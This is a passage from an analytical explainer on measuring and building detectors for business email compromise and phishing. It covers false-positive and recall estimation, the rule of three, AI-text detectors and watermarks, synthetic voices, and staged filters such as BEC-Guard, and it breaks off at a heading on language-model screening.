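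The correction becomes unreliable when the true share is close to the false-positive rate or below it. For example, Cidon and colleagues report that the first stage of the BEC detector has a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0.016%, while BEC makes up about 0.002% of the mail. This stage therefore flags about 0.018% of all emails, and subtracting 0.016% gives the correct share of 0.002%.

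Suppose an analyst uses the same published rates at another company, where the amount of BEC is the same but the detector's real false-positive rate is 0.018%, one eighth higher than the published rate. The detector flags 0.020% of emails, and the analyst estimates that 0.004% are BEC, twice the true value. If the real false-positive rate were 0.014%, one eighth lower than the published rate, the estimate would be close to zero, and at 0.013% it would be negative.

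Chance adds to the problem in small samples. Among a million emails, this detector would flag about 21 BEC emails and 160 legitimate ones. Random variation alone can move that total of 181 by about 26 in either direction, which is more than the number of BEC emails flagged. A larger sample reduces this variation but doesn't correct a wrong false-positive rate. Measuring that rate to within 0.001 percentage points would require checking about six million legitimate emails, and the BEC estimate would still be uncertain by half.

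When fraud is rare, it is easier to check the flagged emails by hand than to estimate the number of false alarms and subtract it. An analyst can read 181 flagged emails in an afternoon and count the 21 that are fraudulent. If the detector's recall is known, dividing 21 by it gives the total number of fraudulent emails.

### Why recall is the hardest figure to know

Measuring recall requires knowing how much fraud the screen missed, but people rarely read the mail it passed. Researchers usually report the share of known attacks that their detector caught instead. This measure leaves out attacks that nobody found, so they cannot lower the score.

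The BEC detector's first stage had 100% recall on a list of attacks compiled by Cidon and colleagues. They searched email headers for messages that used an employee's name with an unfamiliar address, then checked the results by hand. They treated all other messages as innocent. The first stage looks for much the same pattern, so its 100% recall means that it found every attack of the kind the researchers had searched for.

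The team knew of this limitation and also examined five organizations that had reported missed attacks. In the month of the report, the full detector caught 60 attacks at these organizations and missed five that users noticed. The header searches would have missed three of those five, in which the sender posed as somebody outside the organization or used a generic title such as "Accountant".

The lateral phishing study allows a better check because its list of incidents had two sources. In the test period, users reported 61 incidents and the detector found 96, including 47 that users also reported. Ho and colleagues give the detection rate as 96 of the 110 incidents on the combined list, or 87%. But 49 of those 96 are on the list only because the detector found them. Of the 61 incidents that users reported, the detector caught 47, or 77%. Some of the 14 it missed may have used attachments,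 which it was not built to detect.

Users did worse, reporting only 47 of the 96 incidents that the detector found. If users and the detector had found incidents independently, the overlap would imply about 125 incidents in total, 15 of which neither had noticed. The real number is probably higher, because users are more likely to report an email that went to many people, and the detector treats a large number of recipients as a sign of phishing. Both could easily miss a careful email to one person, so the researchers warn that their detection rate may be an overestimate.

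At Berkeley, the detector caught 17 of the 19 known campaigns, a recall of 89%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be between about 67% and 99%, even if the list of known campaigns were complete. The list may be incomplete because most of the additional campaigns came from alerts that earlier versions of the same detector had raised.

### Sampling the mail that nobody flagged

Reading a random sample of unflagged mail is the direct way to find missed fraud, but it works badly when fraud is rare. Suppose a screen catches 18 of the 20 fraudulent emails in a million. The other two are among nearly a million unflagged messages, and an analyst who reads 10,000 of those at random has a 98% chance of finding neither.

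If a sample of 10,000 emails contains no fraud, the true fraud rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If each email has a probability p of being fraudulent, the chance of finding none in n emails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The same bound applies to a detector's error rate after n trials without an error.

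For the analyst's sample of 10,000 emails, 3/n gives an upper limit of 300 missed frauds per million. The screen caught 18, so its recall could be as low as 6%. To show that it missed no more than two per million, the analyst would have to read 1.5 million unflagged emails and find no fraud. At Berkeley, staff dismissed obviously harmless alerts in two seconds each. Even at that speed, reading 1.5 million emails would take more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

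The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the reader recognizes fraud on sight. Bursts of attacks violate the first assumption, so a sample from a quiet month gives little information about the fraud rate in a month when a hijacked account starts sending phishing emails.

Score-weighted sampling makes better use of the analyst's time. The analyst reads a larger share of the emails that scored just below the threshold, where missed fraud is most likely, and then weights her counts to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose she reads 5,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged emails and 5,000 of the remaining 990,000. Each fraud she finds in the high-scoring group counts as two, because she read half of that group, and each one in the low-scoring group counts as 198, because she read one in 198.

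If both missed emails had high scores, she has a 75% chance of finding at least one of them, compared with 2% for a random sample of the same size. This gain depends on the detector having nearly flagged the emails it missed. It gives low scores to frauds it can't distinguish from ordinary emails, and the rule of three still applies to those. If she finds none among 5,000 low-scoring emails, there could still be almost 600 among the 990,000.

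Researchers can also plant fake attacks and count how many the screen catches, as Czybik and colleagues did with their university's filter. This gives an exact recall, but only for emails like the planted ones. The Berkeley team chose not to add simulated attacks to its data because nobody knows how the characteristics of real spear phishing are distributed.

### Test sets made of old email

Researchers without access to a company's mail usually test their detectors on public datasets, where every email already has a label. This makes recall easy to calculate, but the result may not apply to real inboxes. Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025), in *E-PhishGen*, reviewed 100 papers on phishing-email detection and found that most used the same few datasets. Those emails are in English and mostly predate 2010, and ordinary spam is often labeled as phishing.

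The team then retested several common types of detector on eight datasets. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for six detectors that the team trained on CEAS, a collection of about 39,000 emails from 2008.

| Detector trained on CEAS | F1 on CEAS | Best F1 on another dataset | Worst F1 on another dataset |
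|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Support vector machine | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Small neural network | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| DistilBERT (a small language model) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

Five of the six detectors were nearly perfect on emails from the dataset they had trained on, and all six did much worse on other datasets. They had probably learned features of their training dataset, such as its typical topics and vocabulary, along with signs of phishing. Differences in labeling would also lower the scores, since a detector trained to flag spam makes apparent errors on a dataset that counts spam as legitimate.

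Training on seven datasets and testing on the eighth appeared to solve most of the problem for the small neural network, which scored between 0.89 and 0.98. Those scores may be too high, because the eight datasets include two versions each of two collections, so the detector had often seen near-copies of the test emails. On Chataut, a dataset from 2024, the network scored 0.98 after training on the other seven, although it had never scored above 0.75 after training on just one of them.

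Pajola and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write a new dataset of 16,616 emails, half of them phishing. On the English part, none of the older detectors scored above 0.75, even after training on all eight datasets. Detectors trained on Chataut scored 0.69 to 0.71, but a program that flagged every email would score 0.69. Twelve of 14 general-purpose LLMs scored 0.8 or more without training on the task. Because an LLM wrote both the phishing and the legitimate emails, the test shows how detectors handle office email written by one model, which may be easier or harder to classify than real email.

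All of these datasets have a far higher share of phishing than an inbox does, from 16% to 80% of emails in the eight older ones. They are also too small to show whether a detector's false-positive rate is low enough for screening rare fraud. The English part of the new dataset has 5,506 legitimate emails. Even if a detector flagged none of them, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would be 0.054% by the rule of three. At a base rate of one BEC email in 50,000, that would mean up to 27 false alarms for every BEC email.

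## Does it help to know that a message was made by AI?

AI authorship is weak evidence of fraud in email, because honest senders now use the same writing tools as criminals. It is stronger evidence in phone calls, at least when a caller uses a synthetic voice and claims to be a particular customer.

Whether AI made a message and whether the message is fraudulent are separate questions. If the accounts clerk's real supplier asks a chatbot to draft a polite notice about a genuine change of bank, a perfect detector of AI text would flag it. The same detector would pass a two-line request typed by hand by a fraudster who has broken into the supplier's account.

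### How much AI authorship changes the odds

Hao and colleagues estimated that LLMs wrote 14% of BEC emails in April 2025. Dividing 14% by the share of legitimate emails that LLMs write gives the likelihood ratio of AI authorship. The table assumes that one email in 50,000 is BEC and that the AI-text detector makes no mistakes.

| Share of legitimate email written by AI | Likelihood ratio | BEC among AI-written emails |
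|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 7% | 2 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 14% | 1 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 28% | 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 |

AI authorship is evidence of fraud only if LLMs write less than 14% of legitimate email. At 14% it carries no information, and at 28% it halves the odds of fraud. Human authorship would slightly raise the odds of fraud in the 28% case, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 (86% ÷ 72%).

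AI authorship was most useful as a sign of fraud when few honest people used LLMs. Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) proposed it as an indicator for phishing filters, and the company's researchers were building a detector. The article already acknowledged that LLMs help people who write in a second language, and that many emails are too short to judge easily.

Detector mistakes weaken the signal further. The hypothetical detector from the previous section correctly flags 80% of AI-written text and wrongly flags 5% of human text. If AI writes only 1% of legitimate email, this detector flags 15.5% of BEC emails and 5.75% of legitimate ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 14 to 2.7, because people wrote most of the legitimate emails that the detector flags.

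Criminals may use AI more now than they did in April 2025. ITPro reported a figure from Kaseya that AI wrote 40% of BEC emails. If AI also writes 20% of legitimate email, the likelihood ratio is 2. Even if AI wrote every BEC email, the ratio would be only 5, and one AI-written email in 10,000 would be BEC. The screen in the million-email example had a likelihood ratio of 99, and most of its alarms were still false.

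### How much ordinary business email does AI write?

Business email is private, so the available estimates come mainly from surveys. Omni Calculator's *Is AI Killing Your Workplace Personality?* asked 921 US workers in June 2026 how many of every ten work messages they run through an AI tool before sending. Of these, 36% answered none, 36% one or two, 18% three to five, 7% six to eight, and 4% nine or ten. Averaging the low ends of these bands gives a share of 17%, and averaging the high ends gives 26%. At those shares, AI authorship would lower the odds that a message is BEC, with a likelihood ratio between 0.8 and 0.5.

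That range is probably too high for email. The question also covered chat messages, and "running a message through AI" includes fixing its grammar, which a detector might miss. The respondents, recruited through an online research platform, also seem to use AI unusually often, since only 13% said they never use it for work communication. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) describes a Gallup survey from the same quarter in which 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs at all. Of those, 51% used it for writing and editing, which is about 27% of all workers.

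If that 27% used AI for the same share of their messages as the AI users in the Omni survey did, AI would be used in about 7% to 11% of work messages. The likelihood ratio would then be between 1.3 and 2. It is therefore unclear from the two surveys whether AI authorship currently raises or lowers the odds of BEC, but either way the odds change by no more than about a factor of two.

AI text has become common in legitimate business writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that by late 2024, LLMs had written or modified about 18% of the text in consumer complaints about financial services and up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in over a third of sampled English-language webpages published since ChatGPT's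 release. Press releases and webpages are more polished than most email, so these shares don't transfer directly to email.

The share of email written with AI is likely to rise as AI writing tools become part of mail software. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) notes that assistants such as Gemini in Gmail, and agents that act on a user's behalf, already draft and rephrase sensitive business messages.

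### The Teesside test

*Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (Opara, Modesti and Golightly, 2025) reports a small test at Teesside University in England. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 63 phishing emails and tested them on three major email services. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, Gmail 14% and Outlook 4%, according to the university's summary.

The researchers also sent legitimate emails written by AI. Yahoo flagged between 58% and 66% of these as spam, while Outlook delivered them all. The likelihood ratio of Yahoo's alarms was only about 1.5, although Yahoo looks like the best filter if only the phishing emails count. At a base rate of one in 50,000, such an alarm would raise the chance of fraud to about one in 33,000.

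These results are too limited to rank the services. With 63 emails, Yahoo's true recall could be from about 80% to 96%, and Outlook's 4% is two or three emails. The paper appeared online in March 2025, and the providers may have changed their filters since. Yahoo may also have reacted to something other than the writing, since mail from an unfamiliar account can look suspicious whoever wrote it.

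The team then trained its own detectors on features of writing style, and the best reached 96% accuracy. The university presents this as a way to tell AI writing from human writing, but one of the most useful features was the number of imperative verbs, such as "click" and "verify". These verbs are common in phishing whether a person or an AI writes it, so a detector that relies on them is at least partly detecting fraud rather than AI writing.

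### Who bears the errors of AI-text detectors?

The best-known evidence of unfair errors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for an English test and on essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the American ones, according to *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026).

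The 2023 team traced the gap to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. Text with a limited vocabulary has low perplexity, and so does much AI text. When the team used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the Chinese students' essays, the detectors flagged them less often, even though AI had now edited them.

Newer studies find that the errors depend heavily on the detector and the kind of text. Al Ali and colleagues examined the same question in Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. The non-native writers' essays had higher perplexity than those of native speakers, apparently because grammatical mistakes make words harder to predict. However, the simplest of the three detectors, which was trained mostly on news and magazine articles, flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

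In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written between 2018 and 2022. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers used each detector's default settings, so the highest rates may partly reflect badly chosen thresholds. After professional human editing, one detector's false-positive rate on the same manuscripts rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%.

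The best commercial detectors do much better on text that is entirely human. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three of them on 495 passages written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms, while Originality.ai flagged 19 passages, or 3.8%, according to The Decoder. By the rule of three, a detector with no false alarms in 495 passages could still have a false-positive rate of up to 0.6%. Email is also harder to classify than most test material. According to Chicago Booth's account of a similar study, Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), shorter passages tend to be harder to classify. The study's shortest category was under 50 words, and many BEC emails are that short.

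Even an accurate detector can burden honest writers, because many of them use AI to edit their own work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither detector flagged any. After an LLM was used to improve the prose of each abstract, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero flagged 38%.

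Those flags are correct about whether AI was used, but they don't show whether the writer is honest. A company that treated AI text as suspicious would delay mail from suppliers who use an LLM to write in a second language, even if its detector never made a mistake.

### Why a synthetic voice is different

A caller who says "this is Maria Lopez" in Maria's voice is claiming that Maria is speaking, and that claim is usually false if the voice is synthetic. A supplier who sends an email makes no such claim about who chose each word.

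The likelihood ratio can therefore be much higher. In a hypothetical example with a perfect detector, suppose that 30% of impostors who call a bank use a cloned voice, and that one in 10,000 genuine customers' calls contains synthetic speech. The likelihood ratio is then 3,000. If one call in 50,000 comes from an impostor, about one in 18 synthetic calls is fraudulent, which is easily enough to justify another identity check.

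Synthetic speech becomes a weaker sign of fraud as legitimate callers start to use it. If AI assistants made 1% of genuine calls, the ratio would fall to 30, and only about one synthetic call in 1,700 would be fraudulent. Reality Defender's *How real-time voice deepfake detection works in call centers* (2024), a page the detection company updated in October 2026, acknowledges that AI callers often act for legitimate customers and treats routing their calls as a separate issue from fraud.

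The page also reports that a global bank found about 960 synthetic calls among more than 1.7 million in 2024, or roughly one in 1,800. Some of these callers may have been legitimate, so the count does not measure fraud. It also depends on the detector's accuracy, because a false-positive rate of 0.06% would produce about as many flags even if no calls were synthetic.

A bank can recover some of the lost evidence by considering who the caller claims to be. An assistant that says it is calling on behalf of Maria Lopez is not pretending to be her, so the bank can ask for proof that she authorized the call. Speech aids are harder to handle because the caller sounds synthetic but is truthfully claiming to be the customer. Some people who cannot speak use a device that talks for them, and a few use a clone of their own former voice. The bank cannot tell these customers from impostors by the sound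 of the voice, but it can use a one-time passcode or call back the number on file.

### Watermarks and provenance marks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI tool adds to its output. In one common scheme for text, the tool uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before it writes each word, then slightly favors the green ones. Readers don't notice the pattern, but software with the key can count the green words.

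If half of the vocabulary is green at each step, ordinary writing should contain about 50% green words. A 200-word email would contain at least 140 green words by chance less than once in 100 million times. A 30-word email would reach the same 70% share by chance about 2% of the time, so watermarks work poorly for short messages.

The main advantage of watermarking over other ways of detecting AI text is that its false-positive rate follows from its design. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that this rate doesn't depend on the writer's style, so non-native writers face no extra risk of a false alarm. They could still be harmed by a correct alarm if they used AI to improve their writing. OpenAI said it had not released a watermarking tool partly because it was wary of stigmatizing AI use among people who rely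 on it for this purpose, according to Chambers and Kelley (2026) in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*.

The usual objection to relying on watermarks is that fraudsters can choose tools without them. *Paladin* (Pang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker who downloads an openly released model can also retrain it to remove the watermark. If honest companies used watermarked tools and criminals avoided them, a watermark would become a sign of legitimacy. For example, if 20% of legitimate emails and 2% of fraudulent ones had watermarks, finding one would cut the odds of fraud by a factor of ten, while finding none would raise them by only about a fifth. Criminals could then start using watermarked tools to look legitimate.

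Pang and colleagues propose that developers train a model, before releasing it, to insert hidden tags only when it writes phishing content. In their tests, the tags usually let them detect more than 85% of phishing text, even after further training. Because such a tag marks phishing rather than AI-generated text in general, it could have a much higher likelihood ratio than a general watermark. But people can already download models without tags, and a fraudulent request to update bank details can be word for word the same as an honest one, so the model would have to tag both or neither.

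Provenance marks are signed records of where a message or file came from. They are more useful for confirming genuine senders than for catching fakes, because a fraudster can leave out a signature but cannot easily forge one. DKIM signatures on emails and carriers' signed statements about phone numbers already work this way. If the clerk's supplier always signs its invoices, a missing signature is a good reason to check, whether or not AI wrote the email.

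## How do email filters in use keep false alarms low?

The email filters with the lowest documented false-positive rates rely mainly on the sender's history and run closer checks only on the few emails that already look odd. Researchers described three such systems between 2017 and 2019, before criminals had chatbots, and each kept false alarms manageable in a different way.

### An alert budget at Berkeley Lab

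At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Ho and colleagues started with the number of alarms the security team agreed to read, which was ten a day. The lab handled about 263,000 emails on a typical day, so the detector could flag roughly one in 26,000.

Simple rules would have used up this budget within half an hour. For example, a rule that flags emails with a familiar sender name but a new address would have flagged 1.35 million emails over nearly four years, or about 950 a day, because people use personal accounts and many people share a name.

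The detector instead examined only emails in which somebody had clicked a link. This cut 373 million emails to about 2 million without losing any of the attacks the team was looking for, since a fake login page can steal a password only from somebody who visits it.

For each click, the system calculated four numbers from the lab's logs. Two described the linked website: how often employees had visited it before, and how long it had been known at the lab when the email arrived. The other two described the sender. If the email used a known name, the system counted the earlier days on which that name had appeared with that address, and the weeks in which mail was sent under that name every weekday. The second count matters because an impostor gains more from a name that colleagues see daily. Separate versions of the detector covered unknown senders and employees' hijacked accounts.

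The system then ranked the clicks by points. A click earned one point for every other click that was no more suspicious than it on any of the four numbers. The invented example below uses only two numbers, and lower values are more suspicious.

| Click | Earlier visits to the website | Earlier days with this name and address | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 300 | 1 |
| C | 900 | 0 | 1 |
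| D | 2,000 | 400 | 0 |

Click A ranks above B and C because both the website and the sender are new. B and C are each unusual in only one way, which is common in legitimate email. Standard anomaly detectors often flag such cases, and they also flag values that are unusual but harmless, such as an exceptionally popular website. Given the same data and a limit of ten alerts a day, the three standard methods that the team tried each caught three or four of the 19 known attacks, while the ranking method caught 17. The best standard method would have needed 91 alerts a day to catch that many.

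To work in real time, the system compared each new click with the most suspicious clicks of the past month, so the number of alerts varied from day to day. The median was seven alerts a day across 100 randomly chosen days. The system stayed within its budget on 80% of those days and raised no alerts on nearly 20%.

The budget limited the number of false alarms, but almost all alarms were still false. At seven alerts a day, the 1,232-day test would have produced about 8,600 alerts for 17 attacks, a precision of 0.2%. Cidon and colleagues criticized this system because only one in 500 of its alerts was correct.

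The lab could tolerate this because each alert took little time to review. Analysts dismissed 98% of alerts in about two seconds each by looking at the subject line, sender and link. The remaining 2% took about 30 seconds each. Reviewing a month of alerts took one analyst less than 15 minutes, which works out to at most 36 minutes per attack caught.

The design has two serious gaps. An alert comes only after somebody has clicked a link, when the password may already be stolen. Ho and colleagues suggested showing a warning page before the website loads, and calculated that the median employee would have seen two such pages in nearly four years. The detector also could not detect visits to encrypted websites, which now make up most of the web.

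### BEC-Guard's two checks

Cidon and colleagues wanted to quarantine fraudulent emails automatically, with no analyst to dismiss false alarms. Their system, BEC-Guard, has been part of a Barracuda product since 2017. When a company signs up, the software goes through up to a year of old mail to learn which addresses each employee normally uses, though one month of mail is enough for it to work well.

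A sender check then examines the header of every new email. The check is based on how often the sender's name and address have appeared together, whether replies would go to a different address, and how common the name is. An email from "Jane Smith" at an unknown address is less suspicious if thousands of people have that name.

Only emails that fail the sender check go on to a content check. If the email has no link, the software scores its words and word pairs, giving more weight to those that are rare in other mail, and compares the result with labeled examples. Phrases such as "urgent response" score highly. If the email has a link, the software checks how popular and how old the linked domain is. Many honest emails link to small or new websites, so using this check on all mail would raise too many false alarms. It is much more useful for emails that already seem to impersonate an employee.

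The two-part design also made training feasible. Fewer than one in 50,000 emails was a BEC attack, so the team would have had to read about 50 million random emails to find 1,000 attacks. Instead, they used scripts to search the headers for employee names paired with unfamiliar addresses, and used the matches as training examples for the sender check. They then ran the sender check on new mail and labeled the emails it flagged to train the content check.

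The team also used only a small sample of the legitimate mail for training, because a model that trains on 50,000 legitimate emails for every fraud can learn to call everything legitimate. A random sample would have left out rare but innocent types, such as messages that a helpdesk system sends in an employee's name, and the detector would have flagged them. The team therefore sorted legitimate emails into 85 groups by their header features and sampled from every group.

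Cidon and colleagues report a precision of 98.2%, a recall of 96.9% and one false alarm in 5.3 million emails. The false-alarm rate doesn't quite match the other two figures. The test data contained 4,221 attacks in 200 million emails, and at a recall of 96.9% the detector would catch about 4,090 of them. At a precision of 98.2%, it would also raise about 75 false alarms, or one in 2.7 million emails. The team tested the detector on only half of the data, where the same precision implies about 37 false alarms. Dividing 37 by all 200 million emails gives roughly one in 5.3 million, so the published rate may use the wrong total. Either rate meets the team's goal of one in a million.

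The recall figure is less certain, because it covers only attacks that the team's own header searches had found. At the five organizations that had reported missed attacks, recall was at most 92%. One attack that BEC-Guard missed in the main test asked for gift card details, which no earlier attack had requested.

### The mathematics of staged detection

BEC-Guard uses staged detection, in which each detector after the first examines only the emails that the previous one flagged. If two stages each have a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the chance that both flag a legitimate email is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. For a million legitimate emails, false alarms would fall from about 10,000 with one stage to about 100 with two.

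Recall also falls, because a fraudulent email has to trigger both stages. Two independent stages that each catch 90% of fraud catch 81% together, and adding a third lowers this to 73%. If two 90% stages never miss the same email, they catch 80% together. Designers therefore usually set a low threshold for the early stages, so that these stages miss almost no fraud, and rely on the last stage for most of the precision.

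The errors of real detectors are rarely independent, however. For two stages with the same false-positive rate f, the combined rate is:

combined false-positive rate = f² + ρ × f × (1 − f)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two stages' errors on legitimate mail. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both stages always flag the same legitimate emails. With f at 1% and ρ at 0.19, the combined rate is about 0.2%, so the million emails would produce about 2,000 false alarms, compared with 100 if the stages were independent. Even a weak correlation can remove most of the benefit of a second stage, so it helps if the stages use different kinds of evidence, as BEC-Guard's header and content checks do.

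BEC-Guard's published results show how the work divides between the stages:

| Per million emails | BEC emails | Legitimate emails | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 21 | 999,979 | – |
| Flagged by the sender check | 21 | 160 | 11.7% |
| Flagged by both checks | 20 | 0.4 | 98.2% |

The content check wrongly flags about one in 425 of the legitimate emails that reach it, a false-positive rate of 0.24%. If it examined all incoming mail at that rate, it would raise about 2,400 false alarms per million emails. It raises fewer than one per million because it examines only the emails left after the sender check, and one in nine of those is BEC.

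Stages can also run in parallel, with an alarm if any of them flags the email. This increases recall, but the false alarms from each stage add up. The Berkeley detector ran its three versions this way and had to split its budget of ten alerts a day among them: four for known names, four for unknown senders and two for hijacked accounts.

### Phishing from hijacked accounts

A sender check like BEC-Guard's fails when a criminal has taken over an employee's real account, because the name and address are genuine. The lateral phishing detector that Ho and colleagues built with Barracuda therefore compares an email's recipients and links with what is normal for the organization. It needs only past email, while the Berkeley system also needed login records and network logs.

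The detector counts the recipients and measures how closely they match any group that employees wrote to in the previous month. It also looks up how popular the least-known website the email links to is, and checks the text for about 150 words and phrases that are common in phishing. The team trained it on attacks users had reported, with 200 randomly chosen harmless emails for each attack, and retrained it every month with its latest catches and mistakes.

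In the test period, the detector found 96 of the 110 known incidents, or 87.3%. This rate is probably an overestimate, because many of the known incidents were on the list only because the detector had found them. It raised 316 false alarms in 87 million emails, or 3.6 per million. Results were similar at 40 organizations whose mail was not used in training.

Precision was still only 23.3%. The 110 incidents amount to one in about 800,000 emails, so even 3.6 false alarms per million emails outnumber true alarms by three to one. At BEC-Guard's base rate and recall, the same false-positive rate would have given a precision of about 85%.

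The false alarms were also unevenly spread. Over four months, 44 of the 92 organizations had none, while three had 193 between them, about 60% of the total. An average false-positive rate would have been a poor forecast for either group.

### Sender history and wording

All three systems rely more on the history of senders, recipients and links than on the text. The Berkeley detector never examined the body of an email. In BEC-Guard, failing the sender check multiplies the odds of fraud by about 6,000, and then failing the content check multiplies them by about another 400. In the lateral phishing detector, the two recipient features account for 51% of the total feature weight, the popularity of the linked website for 42%, and suspicious phrases for only 6%.

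An email's wording is still useful. Without its content check, BEC-Guard would raise more than seven false alarms for every true one, and the Berkeley analysts used subject lines to dismiss alerts quickly. The 6% weight comes from a crude yes-or-no test for listed phrases, so it is weak evidence of how much a better analysis of the text could add.

Checking a sender's history matters more now that an LLM can write a convincing email for a few cents, because better writing doesn't give a new domain a record of past correspondence. A patient attacker can still try to build one. None of the three evaluations included email from after ChatGPT's release, so they don't measure how well these detectors catch today's fraud.

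Relying on email history also has predictable weaknesses. Most false alarms from BEC-Guard's sender check came from employees who wrote from personal or alumni addresses, and the full system sometimes flagged former employees who asked for their tax forms. The published version also didn't cover impersonation of outsiders such as suppliers.

### Checking a claimed identity against known facts

*PiMRef* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that can catch some impostors without a record of past correspondence. It first uses a small language model to find phrases in which the sender claims an identity, such as "Google Research". It then looks up that organization's real email domains in a prepared list and checks whether the email asks the reader to do something, such as click a link or reply. It raises an alarm if the email makes such a request and the sender's domain is not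 listed for the claimed organization.

The researchers tested the detector on 14,672 phishing emails that an LLM had tailored to 681 academics. It caught 99% of them, while SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, caught 0.15%. The test suited the detector because every email claimed to come from a real organization but used an unrelated address. The detector would not protect a small supplier missing from the list or a company whose real account had been hijacked.

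The false-positive rate was 1.19% on 2,103 legitimate emails. One false alarm was an announcement about Yahoo Finance sent through another domain. Many honest companies also send newsletters and invoices through outside services. If one email in 50,000 were fraudulent, this false-positive rate would mean about 600 false alarms for each fraudulent email.

Liu and colleagues also ran the detector on 10,183 real emails from five university accounts and found a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 87.9%. If the false-positive rate was 1.19%, as on the test set, phishing must have made up about one in seven of those emails. If phishing was rarer than that, the false-positive rate must have been lower. Either way, precision would be below 92.1% in an inbox where fraud is much rarer. An identity check like this one would probably work better as one of a series of checks than on its own.

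### What current filters achieve

Figures for today's commercial filters come mostly from the companies that sell them, and many leave out false alarms.

| Source | Threats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2026), own figures | 59% fewer serious threats missed than the closest rival gateway | Not given |
| Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, own figure | More than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware | Not given with this figure |
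| Proofpoint's *Seeing the Full Picture*, own figures | 99.999% of threats | Fewer than 1 in 30 million messages |
| Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, independent | 99.4% to 99.99% of spam, for nine of 11 products | 0 of 1,177 legitimate emails for those nine |
| Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026), independent, Microsoft 365's basic filter | All 3,704 phishing emails | 5 of 376 legitimate emails |

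Google repeated its 99.9% claim in September 2025, according to Android Authority (2025). The figure combines fraud with ordinary spam, which is far more common and easier to recognize, so a filter could miss most BEC and still block 99.9% of the total.

Microsoft and Proofpoint, an email security company, disagree about which of them misses more threats. In Microsoft's comparison, which covers February to April 2026, its Defender product came out ahead of every rival gateway Microsoft evaluated. Proofpoint counts 408 advanced threats a year per 1,000 users that got past Microsoft. It also objects that measurements taken inside Microsoft's system leave out everything a gateway has already blocked. Both companies have an interest in the result, and neither count would include a threat that every product missed.

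The independent tests are more neutral but much too small to measure rare false alarms. The British testing company Virus Bulletin ran both tests in the table in May 2026. Nearly 99% of the mail in the larger test was spam, whereas fraud screening is hard because fraud is rare. By the rule of three, a product with no false alarms on 1,177 legitimate emails could still have a false-positive rate of up to about one in 400. At that rate, screening a million emails, 20 of them fraudulent, would produce about 2,500 false alarms. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take three million legitimate emails with no false alarms, and confirming Proofpoint's figure would take 90 million.

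Results also vary between rounds. Coro Email Security had no false alarms in the 2026 test, but Virus Bulletin (2025) recorded a false-positive rate of 0.38% for the same product the previous December. Companies can keep their results private, as they did for half of the products in the 2026 round, so the published results may be better than average.

In the Microsoft 365 test, the filter made five errors in 376 emails, or 1.3%, but the underlying rate could be from about 0.4% to 3%. All five emails went to the junk folder, where the recipient could still find them. Virus Bulletin used the filter only as a baseline for testing add-on products and warns against drawing conclusions about Microsoft 365 in general.

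The false-positive rate in that test is about 400,000 times Proofpoint's. Differences in filter quality are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A tester knows the correct label of every email, whereas a company may learn of a false alarm only when a customer complains, and Proofpoint doesn't explain how it counts false alarms that no one reports. A test mailbox also has little real correspondence with the people who write to it, so these tests probably understate how well filters based on sender history can work.

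An organization can avoid some of these problems by measuring errors on its own mail. In July 2025, Microsoft added a dashboard that shows each customer the false-positive and false-negative rates for its own email, according to Redmondmag's *New Email Security Transparency Dashboard for Office 365 Defender* (2025). The measured false-negative rate will still be too low if nobody notices the fraud that gets through.

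## Are language models better at screening email?

LLMs catch most of the phishing in published tests, but none of these tests shows a false-positive rate low enough for screening all of a company's mail. One test included too few legitimate emails to measure that rate. In others, the models flagged from under 1% to more than 80% of the legitimate emails. LLMs look more useful for reviewing emails that another filter or an employee has already flagged as suspicious.

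### From prompt to verdict

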